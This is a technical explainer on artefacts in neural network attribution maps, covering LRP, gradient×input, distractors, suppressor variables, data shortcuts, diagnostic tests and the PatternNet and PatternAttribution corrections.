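# Removing artefact signals from neural network attributions

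## What attribution maps show and how unwanted signals enter them

An attribution map scores each feature of an input by how much it contributes to one chosen output of a neural network. For networks that classify photographs, the features are usually pixels, and the scores appear as a coloured overlay on the picture. Engineers, doctors and researchers use these maps to check what a trained model depends on. They might check, for example, whether a chest X-ray classifier responds to the lungs or to lettering at the edge of the film.

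An attribution map can contain artefacts, which are patterns that do not reflect evidence for the output being explained. They can appear as speckle across an empty background or as a chequered texture unrelated to anything in the picture. Artefacts have more than one origin, and some suspicious patterns are not artefacts. Telling them apart requires following the computation, which runs through the network once forward and once backward.

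### From picture to score

A classifier that sorts photographs into a thousand kinds of object computes a score for each kind, and an attribution map concerns just one of those scores. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, formally describe an attribution method as taking an input with N features and a target output, and returning each feature's contribution to that output's score. In the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) take this score to be the logit, the raw number before it is converted into a probability. "Cat" and "dog" have separate logits, so a photograph of a cat has a separate map for each.

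A simple image classifier is built mainly from linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling. A linear layer computes a weighted sum for each of its neurons j, zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ, where xᵢ is the value of input neuron i and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to j. Convolutions, which slide one small set of weights across the image, are also linear layers. Most layers also add a constant, the bias, to each sum. To keep the formulas simple, we can treat the bias as the weight on an extra input whose value is always 1. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Max-pooling shrinks the image by keeping only the largest value in each small block of neighbouring values.

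### From score to map

The backward pass starts at the chosen score and works down, layer by layer, to the pixels. In its standard form it computes the gradient, which is how fast the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. A linear layer sends values back through the same weights it used in the forward pass. A ReLU lets a value through where its input was positive and blocks it elsewhere. Max-pooling returns the whole value to the position that held the block's maximum, and zero to the rest. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, write the result as a product of weight matrices and masks of zeros and ones. For any single picture, then, such a network acts as a linear function with the gradient as its weights.

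The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, not how much the feature contributes to it. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model of an investor's future capital, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts in two investments. The gradient is 1.05 for the first and 10 for the second. But an investor who put 10,000 into the first and 100 into the second gets 10,500 of the final capital from the first and 1,000 from the second. These figures come from multiplying each derivative by the value of its feature. Applied to an image, this method is called gradient×input. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the feature to zero.

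Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treats the score as a quantity to share out. The chosen output starts with relevance equal to its own score, and every other output starts with none. Each layer then passes its relevance to the layer below by a propagation rule. The basic rule is:

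Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j in the upper layer. The fraction is the share of j's weighted sum that came from neuron i, so i receives that share of j's relevance. The relevance of i is the sum of what it receives from all the neurons above. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it.

For each j the fractions sum to one, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. This property, called conservation, means that the scores in the finished map add up to the output score. If the biases do not count as inputs, they absorb some of the total, so neuron j passes down only its relevance times 1 − bⱼ/zⱼ, where bⱼ is its bias and zⱼ its full sum. Bach and colleagues warn that conservation does not make a map meaningful. In their counterexample, a rule divides a linear classifier's score among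 the features in proportion to the absolute size of each feature's term. The total is correct, but every feature receives the same sign as the prediction, including those that counted against it.

### Why the basic rule equals gradient×input

A toy network lets us compare the two calculations. Two pixels have the values x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. Three hidden neurons compute A = 2x₁ − x₂ = 3, B = ½x₁ + x₂ = 2 and C = x₁ − 3x₂ = −1. The ReLU turns C into 0, and max-pooling over A and B keeps A. The score is twice the pooled value plus five times C's ReLU output, or 2·3 + 5·0 = 6.

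In the backward pass, the ReLU blocks the path through C and max-pooling blocks the path through B, leaving only the path through A. The derivatives are 4 for x₁ and −2 for x₂, so gradient×input gives 8 and −2. LRP passes the full 6 down to A and divides it in proportion to A's two terms, 4 and −1, which sum to 3, again giving 8 and −2.

The agreement is general. If the relevance of every neuron in one layer equals its value times its derivative, the same is true in the layer below. After a ReLU, an active neuron's value is exactly its weighted sum, which is also the denominator of the basic rule, so the two cancel. This leaves xᵢ, the value of neuron i in the layer below, times a sum of weights times derivatives, and by the chain rule that sum is the derivative for neuron i. In both schemes, an inactive neuron has the value zero and passes nothing down, and max-pooling passes everything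 to the largest input. At the top, the derivative of the score with respect to itself is 1, so the assumption holds there and therefore in every layer below. Shrikumar and colleagues published this argument in 2016, and Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) proved it layer by layer in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) extends the result, under certain conditions, to a theory from which many LRP rules derive, and notes that the theory was meant to find something more stable than the gradient.

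The basic LRP rule and gradient×input are equivalent in networks of linear, ReLU and max-pooling layers, so they share the same faults there. This equivalence depends on the activation function. With sigmoid and softplus, whose curves do not pass through the origin, Ancona and colleagues found that LRP concentrated its scores on a few features and failed to give meaningful maps.

### Distractors that cancel only on the way forward

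Much of a picture carries no information about its class, and a good network cancels it. This part is called the distractor, and the part that varies with the output is called the signal. Suppose a network computes the score x₁ − x₂, the object adds 0.5 to the first pixel, and glare adds 2 to both. The pixels are then 2.5 and 2, and the score is 0.5 because the subtraction removes the glare. Gradient×input gives 2.5 and −2, whereas without the glare it would give 0.5 and 0. Most of the map therefore comes from the glare, even though the glare does not affect the score. The entries still add up to 0.5, so a conservation check would not detect the problem.

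Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, say that basic LRP maps look noisy because the forward pass adds the terms together, so opposite ones cancel, whereas multiplying feature by feature leaves each term at its own pixel. The 2016 paper had already tested the effect on a small network for handwritten digits by adding increasingly strong random noise to the images. Maps from the basic rule were crisp without noise and deteriorated as the noise grew. The plain gradient had a noisy background from the start but stayed fairly stable, which indicates that the network kept using the same pixels. The test was preliminary, and the maps were compared visually.

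Setting the second pixel to zero raises the score from 0.5 to 2.5, so the glare's attribution of −2 correctly describes the network's arithmetic. But it is wrong as a claim about where the evidence lies, because that pixel has no association with the object. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, and Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) stress in *Feature salience* that an optimal model has to use it. A map can therefore match what a model depends on and still mislead a reader who is looking for evidence.

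### Patterns from the architecture and the backward computation

Some patterns come from the network's architecture, regardless of the image. One well-documented source is max-pooling, which passes each gradient value back to a single position and zeros to its neighbours, leaving a chequerboard pattern in the gradient. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) traced the gradient back through ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and found that its fine-grained content rose sharply at each max-pooling step. An untrained copy of the network showed a similar trend, so the pattern does not come from training. Average-pooling, which spreads each gradient value evenly, reduced it.

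Even if the chequerboard is a true property of the derivative, this fine detail adds little to a description of the network's behaviour, at least for small changes to the picture. Muzellec and colleagues removed the finest detail from the gradient and used the rest to predict how the network's output would respond to such changes. The error stayed close to that of the full gradient, while blank, shuffled and random gradients all did worse.

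Vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and exchange information between them, also produce unwanted signals in attribution maps. In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) describe grid-like patterns that come from the patch embedding and the routing of attention. These patterns change little from one input to the next, so they explain little about the decision on any particular picture.

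The patterns that a network's architecture creates in attribution maps do not always look like noise. *ConwayNet* (2026) examines networks with built-in lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring units dampen one another. The maps of one such network highlighted the object more than the background, as a user would hope. But adding noise to the background reduced the network's accuracy to 79.8 per cent, while adding noise to the same number of object pixels reduced it only to 85.3 per cent. The maps reflected the sensitivity of the inhibition mechanism rather than what the network mainly relied on.

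### Data artefacts that the model really uses

A data artefact is an incidental feature of the data, such as a watermark, that a model has learned to use. In an attribution map, it can look as out of place as a chequerboard pattern. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks on chest X-rays as several published systems had done, with positive and negative images from different sources. The maps frequently highlighted laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the patient is which. The style of these markers differed between the sources. The researchers then swapped markers between a positive and a negative image. A marker in the style more common among positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the reverse swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly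 less effect.

Here the map correctly showed that the prediction depended on the marker. The fault lay in the training data and in the model that learned from it. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Erasing the markers from the map would have removed the visible sign of the problem without making the classifier any more reliable.

The swap was necessary because a bright marker in an attribution map does not prove that the classifier relies on it. Clark and colleagues trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs on three sets of images: one with a watermark on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, one with it on half of each, and one without it. The classifier trained on the first set exploited the watermark. Its score on a standard measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on images where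 the watermark no longer went with the class. But all five attribution methods gave watermarked pixels roughly twice the average importance, whichever set the classifier was trained on. Between the first two sets, the watermark's usefulness explained at most 3 per cent of the variation in importance. The study used one kind of network and default settings, so the figure may not hold everywhere, but it is a strong reason to alter the input and watch the output. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) did this in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, using an older kind of classifier that was not a neural network. Adding a photographer's source tag to a picture of a car changed its output from "car" to "horse".

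### Clean maps and accurate maps

Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between maps of the same prediction was below 0.5. The tidiest map is not necessarily the most accurate, because the formula itself can make a map look tidy. Gradient×input gives a black pixel a score of zero whatever its weight, because the pixel's value is zero. In a handwritten 4, the gap at the top matters because closing it would make a 9. The plain gradient marks that gap as important, as Kindermans and colleagues observed in 2016, while maps from the basic rule follow the pen strokes and leave nearly everything else blank. Attribution maps can also miss real evidence in other ways. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contained two patterns together, and gradient×input missed one of the patterns.

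*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares Grad-CAM, which weights the features of a late layer by their gradients, with a variant, Grad-CAM++, on a classifier that gathers evidence from the whole hand. Grad-CAM gave broad maps, and Grad-CAM++ gave sharper ones. When the classifier received only the region that the sharper maps highlighted, its confidence fell by 97.4 per cent on average, and the study judged those maps less faithful than Grad-CAM's. Part of this drop comes from the test itself, because a smaller region contains less of the picture.

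A map can look clean yet barely change with the class it is meant to explain. Sixt and colleagues used a version of LRP that keeps only positive relevance to compute maps of one photograph for "Persian cat" and for "King Charles spaniel", and the two maps were almost identical. Versions that gave negative relevance enough weight to avoid this produced rather noisy maps.

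## Finding the source of a suspicious pattern

A suspicious pattern can come from the backward computation, the architecture, a distractor that the network cancels, or a data artefact that the network uses. Four tests help to separate these sources. The first takes the least work and can show that a whole map is wrong before anyone interprets part of it.

### Step 1: Add up the attributions

LRP scores should add up to the output score. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients compare the input with a reference input, so their scores should add up to the difference between the two outputs, as Sarpong and Commey explain. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM have no such target, so the check does not apply to them. A correct sum rules out an accounting error but not a distractor, since the glare in the earlier example passes the check.

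A small gap between the summed relevance and the output score is often harmless. *MambaLRP* (2024) plotted the two against each other for many inputs and traced the remaining gap to the biases. When the gap is larger, the missing relevance may have gone to inputs that the map leaves out, such as position encodings, the numbers that mark where each patch sits in an image transformer's input. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) reports that these received 17, 22 and 9 per cent of the relevance in three sizes of one image transformer.

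A gradient×input sum near zero suggests a normalisation layer. Such a layer subtracts the mean of its inputs and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling every input leaves its output almost unchanged. The sum measures how the score responds when all the inputs grow in proportion, so it is close to zero just below such a layer. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) proves that gradient×input never conserves relevance through LayerNorm, the normalisation common in transformers.

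A map can fail the conservation check and still look convincing. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) applied an LRP method for transformers to five networks containing layers for which it had no rules. The relevance summed to zero on four of them and to 3.08 times the output on the fifth. Even so, the highest-scoring pixel lay on the object in 80 to 98 per cent of images. Their own method, HiLRP, gave sums between 0.13 and 0.77 of the output, so even a method designed for conservation needs the check. Recording the sum after every stage helps to locate the fault, which is in the stage where the sum jumps.

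### A sum three times too large

Attributions that add up to more than the true total are as serious a problem as attributions that add up to less. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a case from OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model, in which the attributions measured how much each internal component, rather than each pixel, contributed to refusing a request. A transformer keeps a running total for each token, called the residual stream, and every block adds its output to it. The contributions of the attention heads, the feed-forward blocks and the initial embedding should therefore add up to the true total, but they came to 3.05 times that amount.

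The calculation had skipped the step where OLMo-3 normalises each block's output before adding it to the stream. For example, if two heads produce 6 and 3 and the normalisation divides both by 3, the block adds 3 to the stream, but the calculation counts 9. Llama and Qwen models normalise the input to each block and add the block's raw output to the stream, so the same calculation gives a ratio of about 1 for those models.

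The original check required a ratio of at least 0.90, so 3.05 passed. Reblitz-Richardson replaced it with a range from 0.90 to 1.10 and put the missing step back. For any one token, the normalisation multiplies each entry of a block's output x by a fixed gain:

g = γ / √(mean(x²) + ε)

Here γ is a learned scale and ε is a small constant. Multiplying each component's contribution by its block's gain brought the ratio to 0.9999 and raised the feed-forward blocks' share from 0.23 to 0.384. Dividing every contribution by 3.05 would have corrected the total but not the shares, because the gain differs between blocks.

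### Step 2: Move the picture

The next test is to shift the input by a few pixels or rotate it by a few degrees, compute a new map, undo the movement on that map and compare it with the original map. If a pattern follows the object, it depends on the picture and may be evidence, a data artefact or a distractor. If it stays on the pixel grid, it probably comes from the architecture. In an example from Wróbel and colleagues, two existing methods each highlight different parts of the object before and after the image is rotated by 5 degrees and shifted 20 pixels across and 8 down.

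The shift should not be a multiple of the patch width or of the network's overall downsampling factor. A pattern that repeats every 16 pixels, for example, lines up with itself after a 16-pixel shift, so it appears to move with the object.

This test misleads when the network itself responds differently at different positions. In *Mind the Pad* (2020), Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues investigated a traffic-light detector that found a light in one video frame and missed it in the next. The detector gave one clearly visible light a score of only 7 per cent, but a high score once they shifted the scene up or down. The cause was padding, the border of zeros that convolutional layers add around their inputs. Padding left lines in the detector's feature maps, which created a blind band across the image. When they switched to padding that mirrors the edge pixels, the detector found lights in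 that band. An attribution map that showed such a band would reflect the detector's real behaviour. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) kept padding effects in its analysis for this reason, although sampling only the centre of each feature map removed them.

Finding the source therefore requires comparing the outputs as well as the maps. Nishankar and colleagues compared both for Swin, a transformer that divides the image into fixed windows. When they shifted the picture by whole windows, the network's computation changed by about 0.07. HiLRP maps kept a rank correlation of about 0.90 with the originals, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for gradient maps. Both methods explained the same network, so most of the gradient maps' instability came from the gradient method.

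A related test changes the pixel values instead of their positions. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) added a constant to the input in a way that had no effect on the model, yet many attribution maps changed. Gradient×input is vulnerable because it multiplies the gradient by the pixel value, which depends on where the scale's zero is set. A pattern that appears under only one choice of zero comes from the attribution method.

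### Step 3: Change the network and keep the backward pass

If a pattern also appears when the same backward pass runs through an untrained copy of the network, training did not create it. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, used this test on two methods known for crisp maps. Guided Backpropagation follows the gradient but also discards negative values at each ReLU in the backward pass. DeconvNet also discards them, but ignores which ReLUs were active in the forward pass.

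In an untrained convolutional network with one hidden layer, Guided Backpropagation reproduced the input photograph. This happens because random filters that respond positively to an image patch are, on average, aligned with that patch. Guided Backpropagation adds these filters together with only positive weights, so their sum resembles the patch. In the plain gradient, positive and negative weights are equally common, so the result is noise.

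The researchers then swapped layers to find which parts were responsible. DeconvNet gave noise until they added max-pooling, after which it too reproduced the photograph. When they replaced the convolutions with fully connected layers, every method gave noise. The crispness therefore came from the backward rules together with the small filters and the pooling, and had nothing to do with the class.

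A layer swap can also show that a pattern that looks like good evidence is an artefact. In *ConwayNet*, the maps of the network with lateral inhibition were 4 to 14 times stronger per pixel on the object than off it, and inserting a convolution in front removed this preference. Some patterns are predictable without any image. Alsallakh and colleagues set every weight to 1 and counted the paths from each pixel to the output. Widening the pooling windows of VGG-19, a standard classifier, from 2 to 3 pixels while still moving them 2 pixels at a time made the windows overlap, which produced a chequerboard in the counts.

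If the pattern disappears in the untrained copy, it depends on learned weights. That still leaves evidence, data artefacts and distractors as possible explanations.

### Stripes and patches in maps of the ocean

*Fact or Artifact?* (Landt-Hayen, Claus and colleagues, 2023) compared the artefacts that three architectures leave in LRP maps. The task was to tell El Niño from La Niña, the warm and cold phases of a Pacific climate cycle, using monthly maps of sea surface temperature from 1880 to 2021. The paper also used synthetic images of 100 by 100 pixels with a known right answer. A square on the left had the value +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and a square on the right was +1 in both. The images also contained random noise and vertical barriers of missing values, with a narrow gap, to represent land.

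The three architectures were a fully connected network, a convolutional network and an echo state network. The echo state network reads an image one column at a time and keeps a fading memory of earlier columns. Its input and internal weights are set at random, and training adjusts only the output weights. The LRP rule kept only contributions with the same sign as the class's target value.

The convolutional network's maps contained square patches, which the researchers attribute to the network's reuse of the same weights across the image. The echo state network produced horizontal stripes when it read columns and vertical stripes when it read rows. The images contained no stripes, and the stripes differed between training runs, so the random input weights were the source. When the network reads columns, all the pixels in a row pass through the same input weights, which can make the whole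 row bright or dark.

The brightest spot in the column-wise maps was the gap in the barrier. Each column received a similar amount of relevance, and in a barrier column it could go only to the few pixels in the gap. The same fault made the passage between South Africa and Antarctica, where the columns contain the least ocean, the brightest area in the El Niño maps. The group had reported this spot in an earlier study, and a reader could easily mistake it for a distant climate link.

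To remove both artefacts, the researchers dropped the missing values, shuffled the remaining pixels, cut them into equal pieces and trained the network on those. The stripes and the bright gap disappeared from both the synthetic and the real maps. The researchers also had to set the leak rate α, which controls how quickly the memory fades. Roughly e^(−αn) of the relevance remains after n steps back. At α = 0.2, all the relevance sat at the right edge and accuracy fell to chance. At α = 0.005, the columns counted about equally, but 63 per cent of the total relevance was left over for the first column. A dummy column of ones at the start absorbed this remainder.

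A map without visible artefacts can still misplace the evidence. The repaired echo state network divided its relevance equally between the two squares, although the right one cannot be used to distinguish the classes. For a reader who wants evidence for the class, half of that relevance is in the wrong place, though Landt-Hayen and colleagues count the equal split as an advantage because the map shows every feature in the image. A fully connected network with a penalty on large weights did better, putting 92 per cent of all relevance on the squares and practically all of that on the left one.

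The study also shows why a layer swap that requires retraining can mislead. Without the penalty, fully connected networks with identical settings learned two different solutions on the ocean data. Some maps centred on the tropical Pacific region that defines El Niño, while others left it out completely, and both kinds of network classified well. It is therefore worth training several copies of each version before attributing a change in the map to the layer.

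### Step 4: Alter the region

The last test is to change the suspicious region and watch the output. If the output changes, the network depends on the region. If the output stays the same, the pattern is probably an artefact, although the network may be using the same evidence from elsewhere in the picture.

Altering a region can create an input unlike anything in the training data. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), blacking out pixels pushed predictions towards unrelated classes. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reports that masking unimportant parts of a scan moved the prediction towards "healthy" while the tumour was still visible. Masking a region of the same size elsewhere is a useful control. Swapping in content from another real image, as DeGrave and colleagues did with X-ray markers, keeps the input closer to the training data.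 Vision transformers also make it possible to leave out the patches altogether, which substantially reduced the bias in the 2022 study.

The opposite problem is a network that hardly reacts to masking. Nishankar and colleagues calculated how well attributions predicted the effect of masking for 118 combinations of network and method. The average correlations were between −0.07 and 0.09, while the typical variation between images was 0.23, so the test could not separate good maps from bad ones. Masking the object itself is a useful check, because if the output still doesn't change, a null result for the suspicious region is only weak evidence that the network ignores that region.

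A test for a distractor should alter the whole suspected disturbance. In the earlier glare example, setting one pixel to zero changes the score, but removing the glare from both pixels does not. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that a suppressor variable can carry more than twice the weight of the real feature, so a large effect on the output does not establish a link with the class. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) extends the warning to permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures the loss of accuracy. Checking the data for an association between the feature and the class settles the matter.

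Sometimes the pattern behind an error is missing from the test image, so there is no region to alter. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a classifier on sheep and cows after adding a red square to the sheep pictures. It then often misclassified sheep without the square as cows. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep because it could not highlight the missing square. They found the cause by computing attribution maps for the training images that most influenced the error. If a cue is already suspected, pasting it into a test image is a simpler check.

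The table matches common symptoms to these tests.

| Symptom | Likely origin | Confirming test | Type of remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum far below the target | Normalisation without a suitable rule, biases, or inputs left out of the map | Record the sum after each layer | Add the missing rule, or report the absorbed share |
| Sum far above the target | Skipped scaling step, or a layer without a rule | Restore the step and add up again | Correct the backward computation |
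| Grid, lines or chequerboard that stay put when the picture moves | Pooling, patches or padding | Untrained copy, or a swapped layer | Filter or average the map; change the layer if predictions suffer too |
| Stripes or bright gaps that change with the reading order | Input format and missing values | Feed the same data in another order | Reformat the input and retrain |
| Crisp copy of the picture, much the same for every class | Backward rule that discards negative values | Untrained copy, or a map for another class | Use a different propagation rule |
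| Speckle that follows the picture, with a correct sum | Distractor that the network cancels | Remove the whole disturbance: the map changes but the output does not | Use a rule that separates signal from distractor |
| Watermark or marker whose removal changes the output | Data artefact | Swap it between images, with control patches | Repair the data or the model, not the map |
| Plausible map for an unexplained error | Learned cue missing from this input | Paste in the cue, or trace influential training images | Repair the data or the model |

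## Removing signals that the network itself cancels out

The glare example showed that a distractor can fill most of an attribution map even when the entries add up correctly. Removing the distractor requires estimating which part of the input is signal, and the network's weights are not enough to do this. In 2017 Kindermans and colleagues proposed two methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, that estimate the signal from training data and use that estimate in the backward pass. Both work well when the signal is always in the same place, but less well when it moves. They are also part of a wider dispute about whether an attribution map should describe the model or the data.

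### A two-pixel example

Suppose each image has two pixels, and a model has to recover a target y between −1 and 1. The image is the sum of a signal s and a distractor d:

x = s + d, with s = y·(1, 0) and d = ε·(1, 1)

The signal changes only the first pixel, while the distractor adds the same random amount ε to both pixels. A linear model with weights w = (1, −1) recovers the target y exactly, because x₁ − x₂ = (y + ε) − ε = y.

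With y = 1 and ε = 2, the signal is (1, 0), the distractor is (2, 2) and the image is x = (3, 2). The output is 3 − 2 = 1. Gradient×input gives (3, −2), whereas multiplying the weights by the signal alone gives (1, 0). The two maps differ by (2, −2), which comes entirely from the distractor. As with the glare, these two entries cancel in the forward pass but remain in the gradient×input map.

Training the model longer would not help, since these weights are already the best possible. Their direction depends mainly on the distractor. If the distractor added twice as much to the second pixel as to the first, the weights would have to be (1, −½), even though the signal had not moved. If the signal moved to the second pixel instead, the weights would become (−1, 1), the original weights with their signs reversed. The weights therefore show how to extract the signal but not where it is.

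The exception is independent noise of equal strength in every pixel. This noise has no structure that weights could cancel, so the smallest weights that recover the signal point in the signal's direction. Experiments are needed to determine whether real networks mostly receive structured distractors or this kind of noise.

### Estimating the signal from data

A good estimate should split the input so that the signal produces the whole output and the distractor produces none of it. These two conditions are not enough, because in the example a signal of (0, −1) and a distractor of (3, 3) satisfy both, yet this split places all the signal in the wrong pixel. Kindermans and colleagues therefore also require that the remainder, after subtracting the estimated signal, contain no linear information about the output. The wrong split fails this condition because its remainder is (y + ε, y + ε), which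 rises and falls with y.

The simplest estimator assumes that the signal is proportional to the output, ŝ = a·y. The vector a is called the pattern. The remainder x − a·y has no correlation with y when

cov[x, y] − a·var(y) = 0, so a = cov[x, y] / var(y)

This amounts to regressing each input on the neuron's output. In the example, if the distractor is independent of the target, the first pixel's covariance with y equals var(y) and the second pixel's is zero, so the pattern is (1, 0), the true signal direction. Neuroimaging researchers had already used the same formula to interpret linear models of brain activity.

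A neuron followed by a ReLU needs a more elaborate version. Its weights have to cancel the distractor only when the weighted sum is positive, because the ReLU turns every negative sum into zero anyway. The distractor may therefore look different in the two cases. The two-part estimator uses one pattern, a₊, for positive sums and another, a₋, for the rest. To derive them, Kindermans and colleagues split the covariance into a positive and a negative part and require the signal to match each part separately. Let y now stand for the neuron's weighted sum, E₊ for the average over inputs that make it positive, and E for the average over all inputs. The positive part then gives

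a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]·E[y]) / (E₊[y²] − E₊[y]·E[y])

Applying the same formula to the remaining inputs gives a₋. The backward pass uses only a₊, but the estimator needs both, because otherwise the remainder could be used to tell whether the neuron had fired.

A weakness of this formula is that its separate positive part changes with the average level of the inputs, whereas the covariance in the simple pattern does not. If y is spread evenly between −1 and 1 in the two-pixel example, a₊ is (1, 0) when the distractor averages zero but (4, 3) when it averages 2. Subtracting each pixel's average beforehand restores (1, 0).

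### Changing the backward pass

The basic LRP rule gives input i a share xᵢwᵢ/y of a neuron's relevance, where y is the neuron's weighted sum. PatternAttribution puts the estimated signal aᵢy in place of xᵢ. The sum y cancels, and the share becomes aᵢwᵢ. Both methods can then run as an ordinary gradient computation with different weights:

- PatternNet replaces each neuron's weights w by a₊. The result is a picture of the estimated signal in the image's own colours.
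- PatternAttribution replaces w by w⊙a₊, where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The result is an attribution map.

In the two-pixel example, PatternAttribution correctly gives (1·1, −1·0) = (1, 0). *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (2020), which builds on this method, describes how PatternAttribution shrinks a network's weights that mainly cancel the distractor and preserves the strength of those that carry the signal.

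Fitting takes three steps and leaves the network itself unchanged:

1. Run training images through the trained network and record the inputs and the weighted sum of every neuron.
2. Compute the averages in the formula and, from them, a₊ for every neuron.
3. For each new map, run the backward pass from the chosen output with the replaced weights.

Kindermans and colleagues fitted the patterns for VGG-16, a standard image classifier, on half of the ImageNet training set. This took three to four hours on four GPUs, whereas training such a network takes several days. Each map then takes about as much computation as one gradient.

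In PatternAttribution, the share aᵢwᵢ contains an average over the training data, not the value of the current input. For a linear model, every image therefore gets the same map, multiplied by that image's output. In a deep network, the map depends on the image only through which ReLUs are active, which positions max-pooling selects and the size of the output. PatternAttribution also loses class sensitivity in deep networks.

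### Tests on VGG-16

The first test measured how well an estimator S separates signal from distractor at a single neuron:

ρ(S) = 1 − maxᵥ corr(wᵀx, vᵀ(x − S(x)))

Here v is the linear combination of the remainder that best predicts the neuron's output. A ρ of 1 means that the remainder contains no linear information about that output. Kindermans and colleagues fitted v on the other half of the training images and measured ρ on 50,000 validation images.

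Random directions removed almost none of the information. The network's own weights, which DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation implicitly treat as the signal direction, did somewhat better than random directions in the first layer but barely better overall. Both learned estimators removed much more. They performed about equally in all but one of the convolutional layers, and the two-part estimator was best in the fully connected layers. This is good evidence that much of VGG-16's computation cancels structured distractors, because the weights would have matched the patterns if the noise had been unstructured.

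However, *Learning Explanations from Language Data* (2018) points out that the quality measure ρ does not penalise an estimator for leaving noise in the estimated signal. An estimator that returns the signal plus a large multiple of the distractor gets a perfect score because the remainder contains no information about the output. An estimator that treats the whole input as signal also gets a perfect score, because its remainder is empty. The paper proposes a corrected measure that also accounts for noise left in the estimated signal, but does not use it to compare the existing estimators.

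The second test covered whole maps. The researchers divided each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked them by total attribution. They replaced up to 100 patches with their average colour, starting from the highest-ranked, and recorded how fast the network's confidence in its original class fell. The two-part estimator produced the fastest fall by a large margin. Treating the unmodified input as the signal, as gradient×input does, produced the second-fastest, just ahead of using the weights as the signal direction. The linear estimator was worse than both and beat only a random order.

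The linear estimator's results show that judging a correction neuron by neuron can be misleading. The estimator had one of the best scores for ρ throughout the convolutional layers, but its maps ranked patches less well than uncorrected maps. Small errors can add up over many layers, and the estimator's weakness in the final layers affects everything the backward pass computes afterwards.

The two-part estimator's success also needs qualifying, because deleting patches measures how strongly they influence the model, while the method is meant to find the part of the input that varies with the target. Testing whether it does so requires data in which the correct answer is known.

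### Benchmarks with known suppressor variables

The second pixel in the two-pixel example is a suppressor variable. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) built a larger version from 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class affected two blobs, at the upper left and lower left. A distractor affected the upper left and upper right, and correlated noise covered the whole image. Any importance assigned to the right-hand side was therefore a false positive.

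The researchers trained linear classifiers and measured how well each attribution method ranked the signal pixels above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the highest signal strength, PatternNet and PatternAttribution scored close to 1. Permutation importance and LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, stayed near 0.6, and LRP scored in between. LRP gave much less importance to the lower-left blob, which held only signal, than to the upper-right blob, which held only distractor.

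PatternNet and PatternAttribution maps for single images closely matched their average maps over the dataset and barely resembled the images. Wilming and colleagues suspected that the statistics of the training data dominated the maps. In a linear model, the propagation rule makes this unavoidable, because the current image only scales the map. The benchmark could not penalise this reliance on training statistics, because the signal occupied the same pixels in every image.

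Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) removed this advantage in *XAI-TRIS*, a set of tasks classifying 64-by-64-pixel images. The signal was a T-shaped or L-shaped block figure on one of three backgrounds: independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing correlates background pixels with pixels under the figure, which makes the background pixels suppressor variables. The study compared 16 attribution methods on a linear model and two kinds of neural network.

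PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well when the figures stayed in fixed positions and the task was linear. They were the best methods in a task where both figures appeared in every image and the class depended on whether both were brighter or both were darker than the background. But their maps tended to show both figures whatever the image contained, which is correct for that task. When the figures moved and rotated from image to image, both methods did worse than in the fixed-position tasks. Ordinary photographs resemble this harder case because objects appear anywhere in the frame.

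Smoothed backgrounds made most methods worse, as expected if suppressor variables mislead them. With moving figures on these backgrounds, nearly every method scored worse than a Laplace filter, which marks edges in the image and doesn't use the model. This was partly because the figures had sharp edges and stood out strongly. But the result shows that a map can score well on such a benchmark without containing any information about the network.

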